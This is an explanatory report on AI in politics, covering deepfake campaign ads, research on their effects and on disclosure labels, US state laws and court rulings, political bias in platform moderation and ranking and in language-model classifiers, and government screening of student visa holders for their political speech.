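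In Michigan, an ad by Front Line Action, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate), used both politics and religion to attack Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim and the Democratic candidate for the Senate. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a fabricated family photograph in the ad that shows El-Sayed with the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. In another invented scene, El-Sayed plays a board game with his half-sister and Piker, using cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group said it had based the ad on El-Sayed's public statements and on documented reporting about him and his associates. The ad included written and spoken AI disclosures.

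A Democrat of another faith would probably also have faced attack ads in that race, but they would hardly have shown niqabs. The CSET taxonomy's field for the basis of harm should therefore list both religion and ideology. The ad also harmed the half-sister, who was not a candidate. It harmed Muslims in general by using women's religious dress as a sign of menace. Disclosing that the women are computer-generated does not reduce that harm, because the insult is the same whether or not viewers know.

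Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, had fallen out with Donald Trump. In the 2026 primary, a pro-Trump group ran AI images of him holding hands with the Democratic congresswomen Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checking into a hotel with them. The narrator called this a betrayal of Trump. Massie said the makers were "hoping the older generation won't realize it's an AI-generated lie". The group targeted him for his politics rather than his party. Tuquero cites a Louisville Public Media report that fakes were also used against his opponent, Ed Gallrein.

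Massie lost by 10 percentage points. Gerbo says the ad "in part, did its job", but a Washington Times colleague, Seth McLaughlin, calls a direct link between the ad and the result "quite debatable". McLaughlin is right to be careful, because more was spent on advertising than in any previous House race and Trump had endorsed Massie's opponent.

Political ads often use AI to show a politician beside someone the audience dislikes. Paxton's primary campaign showed Senator John Cornyn, a fellow Republican, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found Republican sponsors placing opponents next to Hillary Clinton or Ocasio-Cortez. These ads also use the likeness of the second politician, who may not be running in that race.

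The best-known American fake from 2024 was aimed at voters. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, thousands of people received a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice and urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had been working for Biden's Democratic challenger Dean Phillips, admitted arranging it and said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of the call. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The call threatened Biden's supporters, who stood to lose their votes in the primary, more than it harmed Biden, who won. There is no reliable count of people who stayed at home because of the call. A review from the Social Science Research Council concludes that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US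 elections in 2024.

Official records do not always show these differences. The OECD entry *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* groups the NRSC's ads with others and, much as in the WinRed case, lists the general public as the affected party instead of the candidates in the footage.

### Cases outside the United States

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording spread in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to be talking to a journalist, Monika Tódová, about rigging the vote. Both said that it was fake. Slovakia's legally mandated quiet period before elections made a public rebuttal harder. Šimečka's party finished second, and some foreign commentators called the election the first to be decided by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, reject that conclusion. They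 point to widespread distrust of institutions, which made many Slovaks receptive to such a story, and to politicians who had been spreading similar claims without AI. The recording harmed Šimečka and Tódová, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake television bulletin showed the left-wing independent Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Like the Biden call, it posed the greatest risk to the candidate's own supporters, because anyone who believed it had no reason to vote for her. Connolly won by a wide margin.

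The same month, it emerged in the Netherlands that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom ran a Facebook page with AI-made images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing list. Users had posted death threats against Timmermans beneath the images, which could attract threats even if few people believed they were real. Wilders apologised.

Some political deepfakes promote a party rather than attack one. Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the Golkar party used a deepfake of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, to endorse its candidates, who would "continue my dream of Indonesia's progress". NPR (2024) reports that Golkar's deputy chairman posted the video on X. Suharto could not consent, and the video may well have been painful for people who had suffered under his rule. But Golkar was open about who had posted it, and few Indonesians can have thought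 he was alive, so if the video misled voters, it was about what he would have wanted.

### Do the fakes change votes?

Talarico's victory led to headlines that the AI ads had failed. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Neither his win nor Massie's defeat is good evidence of whether the fakes worked, because without them Talarico might have won by more and Massie might still have lost.

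Answering the question properly takes an experiment, in which chance decides who sees the ad. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, combined 59 such experiments on conventional ads from the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. On average, seeing an ad moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Suppose a deepfake works about as well as an ordinary ad, and the voters are evenly divided. With the same power and significance level as in the audit of false accusations, the number of people needed in each group is:

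n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.007² = 80,000

Researchers can reduce this number by asking people how they intend to vote before showing them the ad. Even so, a typical experiment with a few thousand people would miss an effect of that size, even though such an effect could decide a very close race. Most researchers have therefore measured beliefs and attitudes instead of votes.

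In 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed a representative sample of Americans a simulated news feed (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, 2025). Some participants saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in an invented scandal, while others got the same story as audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the other formats were about as convincing. The experiment had about 5,750 participants across its two parts. Video generators have improved greatly since 2020, so the result may understate how convincing a current fake can be.

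A fake can also do more damage within a politician's own camp. *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber et al., 2021) tested a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democratic leader joking about the crucifixion on 278 people in the Netherlands. Those who saw it liked the leader less, but on average their opinion of the party did not fall. Among religious people who had voted for the party, it did. That subgroup was small, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests a reason for giving a seminarian like Talarico lines about a non-binary God, which is to target the voters his faith might otherwise attract.

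In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen argues the opposite in Tuquero's report, saying that such falsehoods used to require a film studio.

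Shelley's point about a lifelike candidate singing in a dress is fair, but the central falsehoods in these ads often needed no AI. Talarico's critics, including Paxton, had often quoted his line about the welcome mat without the part about the lock. El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had claimed in a written statement in August that El-Sayed "believes America deserved 9/11", which PolitiFact's *2026 Midterms* (2026) rates "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade. The fakes made these claims more vivid and easier to repeat in new forms.

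Fakes may also damage trust in real footage. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. About 16 per cent believed Obama had said it. About a third were unsure, and they trusted news on social media less. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main danger is politicians dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video. The surveys date from 2020 to 2022, when people had less reason to doubt a video, so video evidence may now be easier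 to dismiss.

### Whether labels help

Viewers can accept a label saying that an ad is AI-generated and still keep the impression it gave them of the candidate. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with several hundred people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, in some cases after a warning that the video was fake. Many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The person was not a politician the participants already had opinions about, so the effect could be weaker in a campaign.

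Labels can also make people doubt true content. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made participants rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The study used text headlines rather than campaign videos, but the NRSC's Talarico ad raises the same problem. An "AI-generated" label does not separate the posts Talarico really wrote from the remarks someone added, so a viewer could wrongly reject both or accept both. A label that identified which words were his would be more useful.

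Sponsors have a reason to keep labels small. In an experiment New York University researchers reported in 2024, about 1,000 people watched ads from fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. The disclaimers lowered people's opinion of the candidate who made the ad. This fits a survey Greenwood reports, in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. An outside group with a forgettable name has much less reputation to lose, though, and can attack opponents while the candidate it supports stays out of the ad.

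### Satire, free speech and the courts

Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns by the 2024 election, according to PolitiFact. In October 2026, Solender counted four states that prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more that required disclosure. No federal law deals specifically with AI in political ads. A bipartisan bill to ban deceptive AI fakes of federal candidates has not left committee in either chamber.

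Any law against fabricated political media has to account for satire. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a famous preacher because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. A state that wants to restrict fakes therefore has to show that they cause a specific harm and that its law is closely tailored to that harm.

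In 2024 California passed an especially broad ban on the malicious distribution of materially deceptive media about candidates in the 120 days before an election. The law exempted parody only if it carried a label in type as large as the largest other text on screen. Christopher Kohls sued. He had made a mock campaign ad in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, partly because the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen. He agreed that the state had a strong interest in protecting elections, but wrote that the law worked as "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and that critics could answer a misleading video with speech of their own. In August 2025 he struck the law down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because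 it conflicted with Section 230.

Kohls had less success challenging a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown and with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and Kohls's videos, which he labelled as parody, were not. A state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. In the same case, the state's expert on misinformation cited nonexistent articles that a chatbot had invented.

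The two outcomes are broadly consistent. California's law failed largely because it covered obvious jokes, and Minnesota's survived its first test because it did not cover the jokes in question. A narrow law is easier to defend in court but covers fewer fakes.

Oregon's disclosure law covers only depictions that a reasonable person would take for a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, and it excludes satire and parody. Jonathan Lockwood, a losing candidate in a Republican congressional primary, posted unlabelled AI videos of Democratic politicians. One showed Governor Tina Kotek, with glowing red eyes, and Representative Janelle Bynum, with claws, tormenting children in an apparent Satanic ritual. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that state officials were investigating Lockwood in July 2026 and that a court could fine him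 up to $10,000. A Democratic congressional candidate in another district had filed a complaint, which Lockwood called an attempt at censorship. He denied breaking the law.

Lockwood's argument is probably a good one under the statute, since few people would take footage of the governor with glowing eyes as real. It would be much weaker for the NRSC's Talarico ad, which shows him talking to a camera as a politician normally would. A defamation suit over such an ad would also be about whether viewers took the footage as fact, since the sponsor could hardly deny knowing that it was false.

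Opponents of these laws fear that officials, who are often elected partisans, will decide in the middle of a campaign which attacks on their allies are deceptive. Supporters answer that a penalty after the election does nothing for voters who have already seen the fake. Both are right, and this is the main difficulty, because enforcement quick enough to help the candidate also gives the government power over political speech when that power is most dangerous. A clear disclosure rule with a modest fine avoids the worst of that danger, but it depends on labels, which are only partly effective.

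Laws of this kind largely do not cover fakes of unnamed people. Another of Lockwood's posts appeared to show an AI-made crowd of black-clad rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland. The post could turn viewers against left-wing protesters as a group, but a rule about depictions of a real individual does not obviously apply to a crowd of invented people.

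## Automated moderation and ranking of political speech

Political posts, whether fake or genuine, reach voters only if a platform leaves them up and shows them. Platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes most of these decisions. Moderation software removes posts and penalises accounts. Ranking software chooses which posts each user sees first, and a post that ranks low enough has almost no readers even if it stays up.

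### From policy to appeal

Moderation starts with a written policy. People label sample posts as breaking the policy or not, and a classifier learns from those labels to score new posts. Posts that score above the company's threshold are removed or go to a human reviewer, and the author can then appeal. Differences in how political groups are treated can arise at every step, and at Meta they arose at several during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021.

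Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were silencing Palestinians. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. BSR (2022) interviewed staff and examined internal data. The users in question often shared a nationality, a language and a religion as well as a political cause, so the harm cannot be attributed to politics alone. However, BSR listed political participation among the rights that Meta's actions appeared to have damaged.

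The problem began with Meta's policy, which prohibited praise of organisations on a list that draws on US terrorist designations. Hamas was on the list, but it also governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. Palestinians could therefore break the rule by making the kind of political comment that Israelis were free to make about their own government. The penalties were also unusually severe.

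The training labels came from human reviewers, and Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the author's dialect. If a reviewer mistakes a Palestinian expression for a threat, the classifier learns the mistake and repeats it on similar posts. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly for this reason. Using one threshold for all Arabic speakers would then still produce unequal errors, because harmless Palestinian posts would get higher scores.

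Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It therefore detected a much higher proportion of potentially violating posts in Arabic than in Hebrew before anyone reported them, and more Hebrew posts that broke the rules stayed up. In an error that did not involve the classifier, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. This blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to the mosque in Jerusalem.

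Appeals corrected only some moderation errors. A wrongful removal could add a strike to the user's account, and strikes made an account harder to find or its posts less visible. Meta cancelled a strike after a successful appeal but left it in place if the user never appealed. It also did not tell users when it reduced the visibility of their posts, so they had no obvious decision to appeal.

BSR concluded that Meta's bias was unintentional. In a statement on Human Rights Watch's website (2022), a coalition of rights groups instead accused the company of "constant and deliberate actions to censor" Palestinians. BSR had better evidence about intent because it could question the people involved, although Meta paid for the work. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed posts by Israelis and left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

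Meta (2025) reported in its final update that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations by June 2025. Since November 2024 it has prioritized sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no error rates. The company has shelved work on giving more specific reasons for strikes in the areas that still lack them. It also has no reliable system yet for counting the posts it removes under its own rules after a government request.

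BSR found more wrongful removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, but it had no data on how often posts in either language broke the rules, which matters a great deal when comparing enforcement between groups.

### Equal error rates, unequal removals

Suppose two political groups each post 10,000 items, and 8 per cent of group A's items break the rules, compared with 2 per cent of group B's. A classifier catches 90 per cent of violations and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent for both groups.

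| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items that break the rules | 800 | 200 |
| Violations removed (90%) | 720 | 180 |
| Acceptable items removed (1%) | 92 | 98 |
| Total removals | 812 | 278 |
| Share of removals that are wrongful | 11% | 35% |

Both groups and the company can cite accurate figures. Group A can complain that the platform removes 2.9 times as many of its posts as group B's. Group B can complain that more than a third of its removed posts were removed by mistake, about three times the proportion in group A. The company can reply that an acceptable post has the same 1 per cent chance of removal whichever group wrote it.

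These numbers are compatible because they have different denominators. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rules, *t* the share of violations caught and *f* the false positive rate, then:

wrongful share of removals = (1 − *p*)*f* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

When *p* falls, there are fewer real violations to catch and slightly more acceptable posts to misjudge, so mistakes make up a larger share of removals. As long as *p* differs between the groups and the classifier makes some false positives, equal error rates produce unequal wrongful shares. The company could bring group B's wrongful share down to 11 per cent by cutting its false positive rate to about 0.23 per cent, while still catching 90 per cent of its violations. But an acceptable post from group A would then be more than four times as likely to be removed as one from group B, so the company has to choose between equal error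 rates and equal wrongful shares.

Removal totals alone cannot show whether the classifier is fair. Suppose instead that only 2 per cent of each group's posts break the rules, and that the classifier wrongly removes 6.4 per cent of group A's acceptable posts but 1 per cent of group B's. The totals would again be about 812 and 278, but this time the classifier would be badly biased against group A. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to check a sample of posts, including ones the classifier left up, without knowing who wrote them.

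### Suspensions and shared misinformation

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined this dispute in the United States in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

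The researchers looked at which news sites these users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Since many conservatives regard fact-checkers as left-wing, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the result was much the same. MIT Sloan reports that the result held even when only Republicans rated the sites. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, with data from 16 countries.

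This is strong evidence that a neutral policy against low-quality news would have penalised more Trump supporters, but weaker evidence about the policies Twitter actually enforced. Twitter did not normally suspend users just for linking to an unreliable site, and after the Capitol riot in January 2021 it removed tens of thousands of accounts for promoting QAnon. The comparison shows which users Twitter suspended but not which rule it applied to each. Mosleh and colleagues accept that their analysis does not rule out bias, but they argue correctly that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove it.

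A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), relied instead on the judgments of X's users. Users can propose corrections to a post through Community Notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. The study found that this process flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, and found no meaningful excess of Republicans among X's users that would explain the gap. But a count of users does not measure how often each side posts or how many people read its posts, and a post with more readers has more chances to attract a note.

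Which side is penalised more may also depend on the rule. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic. Strictly enforcing a rule against toxic language could therefore penalise liberals more, at least for this kind of post, while a rule against misinformation would penalise conservatives more. A company's choice of which rule to enforce most strictly can have political consequences even if it enforces each one fairly.

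In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission held an inquiry into alleged censorship by technology companies. Tech Policy Press published one response, which argues that conservatives experience more moderation largely because they share more low-quality content, and that ranking algorithms are more likely to reward right-leaning posts.

### How a feed can favour a party

A ranking system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. It estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

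Suppose a ranking formula counts a reply ten times as much as a like. A post about a budget has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 4 + 10 × 0.2 = 6. An insulting post about a rival has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12. The insulting post ranks higher even though fewer people like it. The formula contains nothing about parties, but it benefits whichever party posts more insults. A platform can also boost particular accounts or topics, and that could be openly political.

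*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that outsiders have been able to study X's ranking code since the company published it in March 2023. They cannot tell from the code alone which party benefits, because that also depends on how people post and react.

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological feed, which gave it an unusually good way to measure the effects of ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), a study by a team working for the company, compared those users with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. It defined amplification as the extra reach that tweets gained under ranking, so 100 per cent means double the audience. Between April and August 2020, amplification was 167 per cent for Canada's Conservatives and 43 per cent for its Liberals, so ranking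 raised the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by about 87 per cent (2.67 ÷ 1.43). In Britain the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Germany was the only one of the seven countries studied without a significant difference between left and right.

Among individual politicians, though, party was not significantly related to amplification. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each reader only once. If Labour's politicians all gained the same new readers while each Conservative gained different ones, the Conservatives' combined reach would grow more. The researchers also found that far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. Among American news sites, right-wing sites were amplified slightly more than left-wing ones under AllSides' ratings of their politics, and clearly more under Ad Fontes'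 ratings.

Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, right-leaning accounts may have gained exposure because they posted more agitating content or because the platform's owner paid attention to them, rather than because of their political stance. If agitating content fully explains the gain, a left-wing account that posted the same way would gain as much. An owner's attention is harder to call neutral, since he may well choose accounts whose politics he likes.

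Audits of X since then have mostly found an advantage for the right. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) covers the posts of 436 German politicians. X's default "For You" feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party, while politicians from the governing Social Democrats appeared about one-twelfth as often as expected from their share of posts. Share of posts is a crude benchmark, because a politician with many enthusiastic followers should appear more often than one with few readers. The researchers suggest that the AfD and the left-wing populist BSW may simply have attracted more likes and reposts.

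For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model operated each account as one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey of political types, and chose what to like and whom to follow. The "For You" feed contained more right-leaning content than the chronological feed for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas. It did not significantly boost left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning personas less of it than their chronological feeds did. The study's weak point is that a language model playing a conservative may not use X the way conservatives do.

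*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using new accounts created every week from April 2024 in Texas, New York and Georgia. Partisan accounts first played up to 400 videos favouring one party, then played TikTok's recommendations for six days. In 323 usable runs, Republican accounts received about 11.8 per cent more videos that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos from the opposing side. Most of the difference came from videos attacking a party.

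The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, but they could not see how long real users watched each video. If viewers watched attacks on Democrats for longer, a system that maximises viewing time could produce the same gaps. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about 23 per cent of the distinct videos recommended. They found no significant partisan difference between these videos and a sample of the rest.

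### From reach to opinion

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main sample had 4,965 people, some of whom also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

On X in 2023, conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, at 33 and 17 per cent of the ranked feed. The claims that the algorithm favoured conservatives and that users saw mostly liberal politics could therefore both be accurate.

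The largest political change affected news organisations, whose posts were 58 per cent less likely to appear. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5 to 3.7 per cent of posts and conservative outlets from 3.2 to 1.3 per cent. Both lost a little over half of their share, but liberal outlets lost more percentage points because they started with a larger share. As with moderation, treating both sides in nearly the same way affected one side more.

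The ranked feed also changed some opinions. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the effect, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

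Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people who tried the ranked feed started following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Only about a quarter of participants had started on the chronological feed, so the opinion results are based on roughly 1,200 people.

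This asymmetry may explain why experiments at Meta found so little. During the 2020 election, academics working with the company moved Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds and detected no change in their political attitudes. Another experiment reduced the posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. But these users had already spent years with Meta's algorithm. The experiments show that removing it for a few months had little effect, but not what effect it had when people first encountered it.

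### Language models as moderators

Researchers often use language models to decide which posts are political and which side they favour. In the TikTok audit, three models voted on each video, and people checked a sample of the results. Platforms can moderate posts in a similar way, by giving a model a policy and a post and asking whether the post breaks the policy. They can then change the policy by rewriting the instructions instead of collecting thousands of new labels. But the model also has associations from its training, including some about which opinions are normal and which are extreme.

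*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026) tests how well 26 models recognise political lean. Each model rated about 1,000 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), based on the headline and opening paragraph. The correct answer was the rating the news aggregator Ground News gives the outlet. The article counts below are approximate because the published figures count answers across all 26 models.

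| Rating of the outlet | Articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% |
| Center | 353 | 47.6% |
| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% |

The abstract gives the far-right figure as 2.0 per cent. The contrast with 19.2 per cent for the far left is the audit's most striking result, but also one of its least secure, because it rests on three far-left articles. The models gave about 15 correct answers in each category, out of 78 for the far left and 728 for the far right, so a single easy far-left article could have produced most of the difference. The gaps between left and right, and between lean left and lean right, are in the same direction and rest on many more articles, so the models probably do match the ratings of right-wing outlets less often.

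On average, the models' ratings were 0.26 points to the left of Ground News's. Sakhawat and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to rate neutral articles as left-leaning. That may explain part of the difference, but the average covers every category, and rating far-right articles as moderately right-wing also shifts it to the left. The size of the errors implies an average rating of about +1.1 for far-right articles, close to "lean right". Far-left articles averaged −1.7.

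The low accuracy is a reason to doubt both the models and the test. Together, the category results imply that about 34 per cent of all answers were correct, while a program that always answered "center" would have scored 33 per cent. But many of the wrong answers may have been reasonable, because Ground News rates outlets rather than articles. If a far-right website publishes a plain report of a storm, a model that correctly labels the report neutral is marked wrong.

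Platforms do not usually ban articles for being far right, so the audit does not measure how well these models would enforce rules on threats or hate speech. The audit is more relevant to a company that wants a model to balance a news feed. If the model classified neutral articles as left-wing, it would rate a balanced feed as left-leaning and add right-wing articles to correct it. The models' economic positions on political questionnaires had almost no relationship with their errors on economic news, so a company could not predict such errors from a model's apparent politics.

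The newest models in the audit date from August 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Testing the newer models would not fix the audit's labels, which describe the wrong thing. A proper test of a language model as a moderator would use posts that clearly break or clearly follow a stated rule, with matching versions for each party, and would count missed violations and wrongful removals separately for each party.

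## AI used to identify and act against people for their political views

A platform that misjudges a political post can remove it or suspend its author, but a government that makes the same mistake can cancel the author's visa, end their career or arrest them. Governments also punish people whose views they have understood correctly, and a more accurate system does more harm in those cases.

### The pipeline

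Most systems for identifying people by their politics follow the same sequence. An agency collects material such as posts, camera footage, lists of names or workplace messages. Software or an analyst infers a person's political views from it and flags the person with a score, an entry on a list or a written report. An official then decides what to do, and the person may lose their visa, job or liberty.

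Each step can go wrong. An agency can attribute an account to someone else with the same name. A classifier can label a quotation or a bitter joke as an endorsement, and the people who labelled its training examples may not have known the dialect, as probably happened with Arabic at Meta. The flag also omits context, and an official who reads "supports Hamas" in a summary may never open the post itself.

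People can seldom correct these errors. A Facebook user can at least see that a post has been removed, but agencies do not normally tell people that they have flagged them, and sometimes do not tell them the result. GBH's *Boston federal court case on foreign students free speech rights nears completion* (2025) covers testimony about Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student. The State Department revoked her visa without telling her, although it commonly informs visa holders and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had asked it to inform her. Agents arrested her in March 2025. A court released the government's dossier on her to the public in January 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*.

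### Student visas in the United States

In March 2025 senior State Department officials described a new programme called "Catch and Revoke", in which AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. According to Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025), reviewers were looking for sympathy with terrorism expressed after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. A post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. One official argued that ignoring publicly available information would be negligent. According to Dawn's *Rights advocates concerned by reported US plan to use AI*, free-speech advocates objected that AI was unsuited to judging speech about such a complicated conflict. Axios did not name the officials, who gave no error rate for the software.

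A lawsuit by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association revealed much more about how the government chose several of the people it arrested. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) sets out the findings from a nine-day trial, none of which the government explicitly contests on appeal. The largest source of names was Canary Mission, a website that lists people as anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A "Tiger Team" of analysts reviewed more than 5,000 names from the site, as well as names from other sources, and wrote reports on about 200 protesters that included unchecked allegations.

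Andre Watson, a senior homeland security official, sent the State Department every referral he received through this process. John Armstrong, the senior official in the department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, and his staff then assessed whether a person's activities were antisemitic or supported terrorism. Armstrong had no formal training or guidance on what those terms meant. He thought calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be grounds for deportation.

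People carry out every step in this account, and it mentions no AI tool. The AI Incident Database has archived the Axios report, but its own test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. By that test, the cases of Öztürk and the other four people examined at the trial are poor examples of AI harm. A court has found a political motive, but nobody has shown what the AI did, whereas in false accusations by chatbots the AI's role is obvious and the political motive is unproven. AAUP estimates that potentially hundreds of people were targeted, so AI may have started some of the other cases.

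The government also denies a political motive. Armstrong testified that the revocations rested on long-standing immigration law and that there was no policy of targeting people for their ideology, according to GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025). But an internal memo had warned that courts would probably scrutinise one removal closely because it could be based on "protected speech", Good Morning America reported from the trial.

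Judge William Young ruled against the government in September 2025. He found that officials had picked out a few people for their speech to frighten others into silence. He found no plan to remove every noncitizen with pro-Palestinian views, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reports. A State Department spokesman said afterwards that the department would keep revoking the visas of people who endanger Americans, according to JNS's *DHS federal judge stokes embers of hatred by ruling against deportation*.

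### Three lawsuits and what they decide

| Case | What it challenges | Main rulings | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AAUP v. Rubio* (Boston) | Arrests and deportations over pro-Palestinian advocacy | Unconstitutional; policy set aside in January 2026, injunction refused | Both sides' appeals pending in August 2026 |
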